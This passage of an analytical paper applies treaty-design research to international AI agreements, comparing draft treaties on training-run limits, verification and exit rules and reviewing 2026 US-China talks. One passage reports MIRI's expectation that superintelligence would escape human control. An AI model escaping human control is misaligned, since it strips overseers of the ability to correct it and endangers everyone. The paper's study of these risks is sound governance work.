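Budlong studied which features help an agreement last, using the 29 agreements in Kreps's dataset that entered into force. She applied qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of features shared by the cases with a given outcome. A feature counts as necessary if the outcome rarely occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome usually occurs when the feature is present.

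A nuclear-armed member and the absence of technology transfer provisions both emerged as necessary for a treaty to last long. A body for settling disputes and, surprisingly, the absence of verification provisions were each sufficient but not necessary. Budlong suggests that there may be an ideal level of verification.

The finding on technology is the least informative. Very few of the agreements transferred technology, so most long-lived agreements would lack such a provision even if it did no harm. The coding was also broad enough to count an agreement under which the United States supplied equipment for a hotline to Moscow.

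The result for verification could arise because negotiators leave it out of agreements that require little of states. States have no reason to abandon a promise that does not constrain them. They can also remain in a treaty while breaking it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force for more than fifty years without inspections. Budlong studied longevity instead of compliance and argues that states stay in an agreement because it is useful to them. That is reasonable, but a government can find an agreement useful because nobody checks whether it complies.

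Measuring success by longevity also penalises agreements that were meant to be short. SALT I had a five-year term, and the two governments intended to replace it. Four yes-or-no features make 16 possible combinations, and the sample averages fewer than two agreements for each, so reclassifying one or two treaties could change the results.

Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, studied 43 arms control negotiations and agreements, including talks that failed. Agreements lasted longer when they had a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures. Nelson argues that such measures help rivals cope with several kinds of uncertainty over time. Narrow, short agreements, in this account, are easier to reach but less durable. But rivals who already trust each other may find it easier to agree on a wide range of terms, and their agreements would probably last longer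 anyway.

Nelson's main example of durability is the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. In 2013 it seemed to have survived the end of the Cold War, and Nelson credited its intrusive confidence-building measures for its lasting success. Russia left the treaty in 2023, and Lippert scores it as only a partial success.

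## How AI agreements compare with the treaties studied

Governments have concluded very few agreements on advanced AI, so researchers cannot yet test the conjectures on them directly. They can instead ask whether an AI agreement would have to solve problems similar to those behind the treaties already studied. The answer depends on what governments would promise, which could range from a joint scientific report to a ban on the largest AI projects.

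### Three kinds of AI agreement

Most proposals for AI agreements focus on training runs, in which a developer creates an AI model by having many chips process huge amounts of data, often for weeks or months. Developers measure the total computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models.

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

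| Agreement | Incentive to cheat | Dispute over who gains | Uncertainty | Most similar treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research and standards | Weak | Moderate | Low about behaviour, high about the technology | Technical standards, the 1992 climate convention |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Moderate, but strong if a lead would last | Moderate | High about both | Confidence-building measures in arms control |
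| Limits on training | Strong | Severe | High about both | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the INF Treaty, SALT I |

Few governments would be tempted to cheat on a shared standard, because a country that ignored an agreed safety test would mainly lose other countries' trust in its models. They would still argue over whose test to adopt. Governments have begun to pool what they know about AI, as C2 predicts when a subject is uncertain. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which reports on the evidence but cannot regulate.

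Secrecy can limit even this kind of cooperation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes joint tests of American models by the British and American AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that assess advanced AI. Tests that require deep access to a model may be possible only for the institute in the developer's own country. Other countries would then have to trust its results.

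Under an advance notice agreement, governments could keep developing AI but would have to declare large training runs before starting them. A country's gain from hiding a run would depend on the advantage of surprise, which would be small if rivals could catch up in a few months.

Limits on training combine all the difficult problems. A country that secretly exceeded the limit could end up with much more capable AI than its rivals. A limit could also lock in the current ranking of countries, as the missile freeze proposed in 1964 would have done. The similar treaties in the table all came from successful negotiations, but a fair comparison would also include the many arms control talks that failed.

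### Three published texts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies have already carried out.

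Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow large training runs to continue unless safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. Their proposal is an outline rather than a full legal text. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which they call the first legally binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit training.

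| | MIRI draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Open to all, led by the United States and China | Must include the United States and China | Council members, the EU and states that helped negotiate it; others by invitation |
| Monitoring | Central technical body, on-site inspectors and national intelligence | Audits by safety institutes, chip tracking and inspections | Governments report on themselves |
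| Decisions | The United States and China must agree | Institutes set the threshold; no voting rule | Every party must accept an amendment |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Not specified | No end date |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up its large chip clusters | Not specified | Three months' notice |

Of the three, only the Council of Europe convention can serve as evidence of what governments choose. The other two show what researchers think governments should choose, so a match between them and the conjectures does not support rational design theory. Comparing them with the conjectures can still show which design problems the drafters noticed and which they missed.

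### Membership and voting

M1 predicts restrictive membership where the incentive to cheat is strong. The MIRI draft instead aims to include every country, because a single country outside the agreement could build superintelligence. It encourages countries to join by denying AI chips to non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade ban. This could plausibly work because a few companies in a few countries make almost all advanced AI chips.

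Control is much less inclusive. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries would have almost no formal power. This arrangement fits V2, since these two countries' participation is vital, and V3, since each keeps a veto while the future is uncertain.

Another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders. The majority rule fits V1, which predicts that states give up vetoes as the group grows. The two versions address the same danger but have nearly opposite voting rules, so the conjectures on control are of little use to negotiators here.

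The choice would determine whether the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Either could do so in the version with two vetoes, because an inspection requires the council's consensus. In the version with 15 members, a majority could approve one. Challenge inspections are even harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they go ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop them.

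The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves a similar question open. The proposal requires a pause if the institutes find the risk unacceptable, but it does not specify what happens when they disagree, for example if the American institute approves an American model that a Chinese body considers too dangerous. China also had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

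### Monitoring, duration and exit

Koremenos's corrected version of C1 predicts that treaties will rely on self-reporting when cheating is not tempting and on outside monitors when it is. The Council of Europe convention relies on self-reporting, which suits its modest obligations. They exclude national defence and give governments a choice about how to deal with private companies. But governments that use AI to abuse rights have reasons to hide it, so self-reporting may be too weak for the cases that matter most.

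The MIRI draft provides for much more monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared facility. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must give written approval before a training run between the two thresholds can start. Each country may face up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

Its central body would do less to protect secrets than a neutral inspectorate could. The draft tells individual inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but it requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues want each country to be able to verify compliance for itself. Sharing everything may be politically necessary, but it gives up the main advantage of a neutral agency.

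F1 predicts flexible terms for a subject as uncertain as AI, yet the draft has no end date. Most of its flexibility is in the technical limits. The head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Environmental treaties also make technical lists easier to change than main obligations. Without an end date, a country can't use an approaching deadline to demand weaker rules, but the draft also doesn't provide the kind of bargaining power that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term gave to countries without nuclear weapons.

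The 12-month notice period for withdrawal is four times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, which fits the finding that treaties with strong incentives to cheat have longer notice periods. A departing country would also have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment, a requirement for which Scher and colleagues acknowledge they found no clear precedent. Such a strict exit rule could discourage countries from joining, but staying out would also be risky, since the draft allows members to sabotage or attack dangerous AI projects in any country.

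### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley (2026) opens *Proving the Negative* with this episode and argues that AI agreements would face a worse version of the same problem.

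Daley's example is an American-Chinese agreement to declare training runs above a certain size. A monitor would need to know how many chips a facility has, how they are connected and how heavily it uses them. The same information could reveal how fast a country can expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do military work. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

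Daley adds that AI makes the trade-off unstable. Better analysis helps a monitor detect a forbidden run, but it also helps a rival work out a laboratory's plans by combining harmless-looking records with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. A government must also consider what future systems could extract from records it hands over today. The government therefore shares less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival asks for more access, and domestic opponents of the agreement can cite every remaining gap as proof that nobody can verify compliance.

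In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections could work if they brought the chance of detection to between 31 and 60 percent. If better analysis made access dangerous at 25 percent, no level of inspection would be acceptable, which would prevent any agreement that depended on inspectors. But the same analysis might let satellites and spies reach 31 percent on their own, making inspectors unnecessary. Daley gives good reasons to expect both effects but no evidence about which would be larger.

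The proposed remedy, "filterability", is to design the monitoring so that the inspected country can check exactly what it has revealed. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory did this for one narrow question. Daley cites recent work that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks but regards it as unproven against a hostile government. Joint testing before negotiations could help. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods later included in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, though AI negotiators would not have that long.

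Inspectors may also have less time to catch violations of an AI agreement. They may still be able to respond to a missile factory discovered after a year, but if they discover a training run after it ends, the developer may already have copied the model. Daley therefore recommends monitoring during the run and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

### Fast progress, private companies and a few powerful states

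*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists three differences between AI and nuclear weapons, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it advances much faster than treaty negotiations.

The speed of progress is the most serious of these for a limit based on computing power. According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would need about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about four weeks.

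Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimates that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of 7.2. Daley adds that developers can improve a model's performance without another training run by letting it compute for longer when it answers. The MIRI draft therefore also bans some research, which would be much harder to monitor than a building full of chips, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations.

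Earlier treaties also dealt with changing technology, so this difference can be overstated. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule and the changes in American and Soviet missile limits are precedents for frequent revision, but neither shows that governments can keep up with a threefold change every year.

AI's digital nature matters less for now because the largest training runs still require physical data centres with a great deal of power and cooling. The models are easier to hide, since anyone with a copy can store it on ordinary equipment.

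Private companies develop AI, but earlier treaties also depended on private companies complying. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed laws to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Shipping companies also had to carry out the tanker rules. Companies influence what governments will accept, too, so the research on trade agreements and lobbying may be as useful a guide as the research on arms control.

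AI is more like the Cold War than climate change because only a few countries lead. Two governments can negotiate more easily than 190, and each can retaliate against the other directly. But other countries could catch up if the two restrained only themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years. A two-country agreement might therefore work at first but need wider membership before long.

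### Lasting advantages and unknown odds

The usual logic of repeated cooperation assumes that the victims of cheating can respond. A country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to prevent that. In the repeated game described earlier, a cheat receives P in every later round. Suppose instead that cheating succeeds with probability *q* and then brings a larger reward, W, in every later round. If it fails, the cheat receives P as before. Cooperation pays when

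R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δ[*q*W + (1−*q*)P]/(1−δ).

With R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and W = 9, the results are as follows.

| Chance that cheating brings a lasting lead | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.71 |
| 25% or more | None is high enough |

Normally, governments that care more about the future find it easier to cooperate. But if cheating might win a lasting lead, caring about the future also makes cheating more attractive, and above a certain chance of success no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. Monitoring can still help by catching an attempt early, which lowers *q*, the chance that it succeeds. Daley accepts that a leading country would have no incentive to join even an advance notice agreement if it expected its lead to be decisive.

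A belief that a lead will last can prevent an agreement even if the belief is wrong. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, a shorter time than many American officials expected. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy while keeping its own weapons until controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972, when their forces were closer to equal.

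Scher and colleagues question whether winning the race would be an advantage, because they expect superintelligence to escape human control and the winner to suffer along with everyone else. If governments shared this expectation, W would be negative and nobody would want to cheat. The severity of the enforcement problem therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about the danger. If one government expects disaster and the other expects victory, only the first will see the need for an agreement.

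Nobody can calculate the odds of these outcomes from past cases. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad result, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more. These figures are opinions about an event that has never happened. Wendt's objection to the 2001 theory implies that negotiators would struggle to list in advance the events that should release a country from its promises.

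Governments may not need to list possible surprises in advance to write flexible terms into an AI agreement. The MIRI draft's exit clause closely resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, and neither specifies which "extraordinary events" justify leaving. Governments also negotiated the early climate agreements without knowing how severe warming would be. But flexible terms protect governments only if those governments survive a surprise and can respond to it. A country can tighten a climate target at the next review if the target proves too weak, but it may not get another chance after losing control of an AI system.

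### Negotiations in 2026

The agreements the United States and China have reached so far are much more modest than the draft treaties. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The channel's nearest precedent is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two countries also planned formal talks on AI by November, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

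Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Compliance would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it. In the same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

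Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that neither country has enough incentive to accept ambitious rules in advance. Verification would expose valuable secrets, and governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Leicht expects agreements to follow a crisis or an arms race that has become too expensive, as the Washington naval treaty did, and recommends preparing narrow proposals that leaders could adopt quickly. The 2026 agreements are consistent with this view, but they also show that the two governments will take small steps without a crisis.

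*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, a 2026 essay in a UC Davis law journal, applies rational design theory to the choice between a single AI treaty and several targeted agreements. It compares AI with earlier technologies to identify separate cooperation problems, and recommends a targeted agreement for each. It considers armed conflict, particularly autonomous weapons, a suitable place to start.

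Narrow agreements leave less to argue about, but S1 and S2 suggest they also give countries fewer chances to trade concessions across issues. A narrow AI agreement could still attract members by offering access to chips or foreign markets, just as the ozone treaties attracted them with payments and a trade ban.

States have already found it difficult to agree on rules for autonomous weapons. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting international rules and gave experts two years to do so, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. By the middle of the conference, 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes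 the weaker result to American and Russian opposition.

That opposition was effective because all 128 parties to the convention must agree, as Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) explains in its summary of a Guardian report. Contrary to V1, this large group has kept individual vetoes. Supporters of a binding treaty could negotiate elsewhere without the countries that object. Governments did this with the 1997 mine ban after talks under the same convention had produced only partial restrictions. They obtained a complete ban, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.
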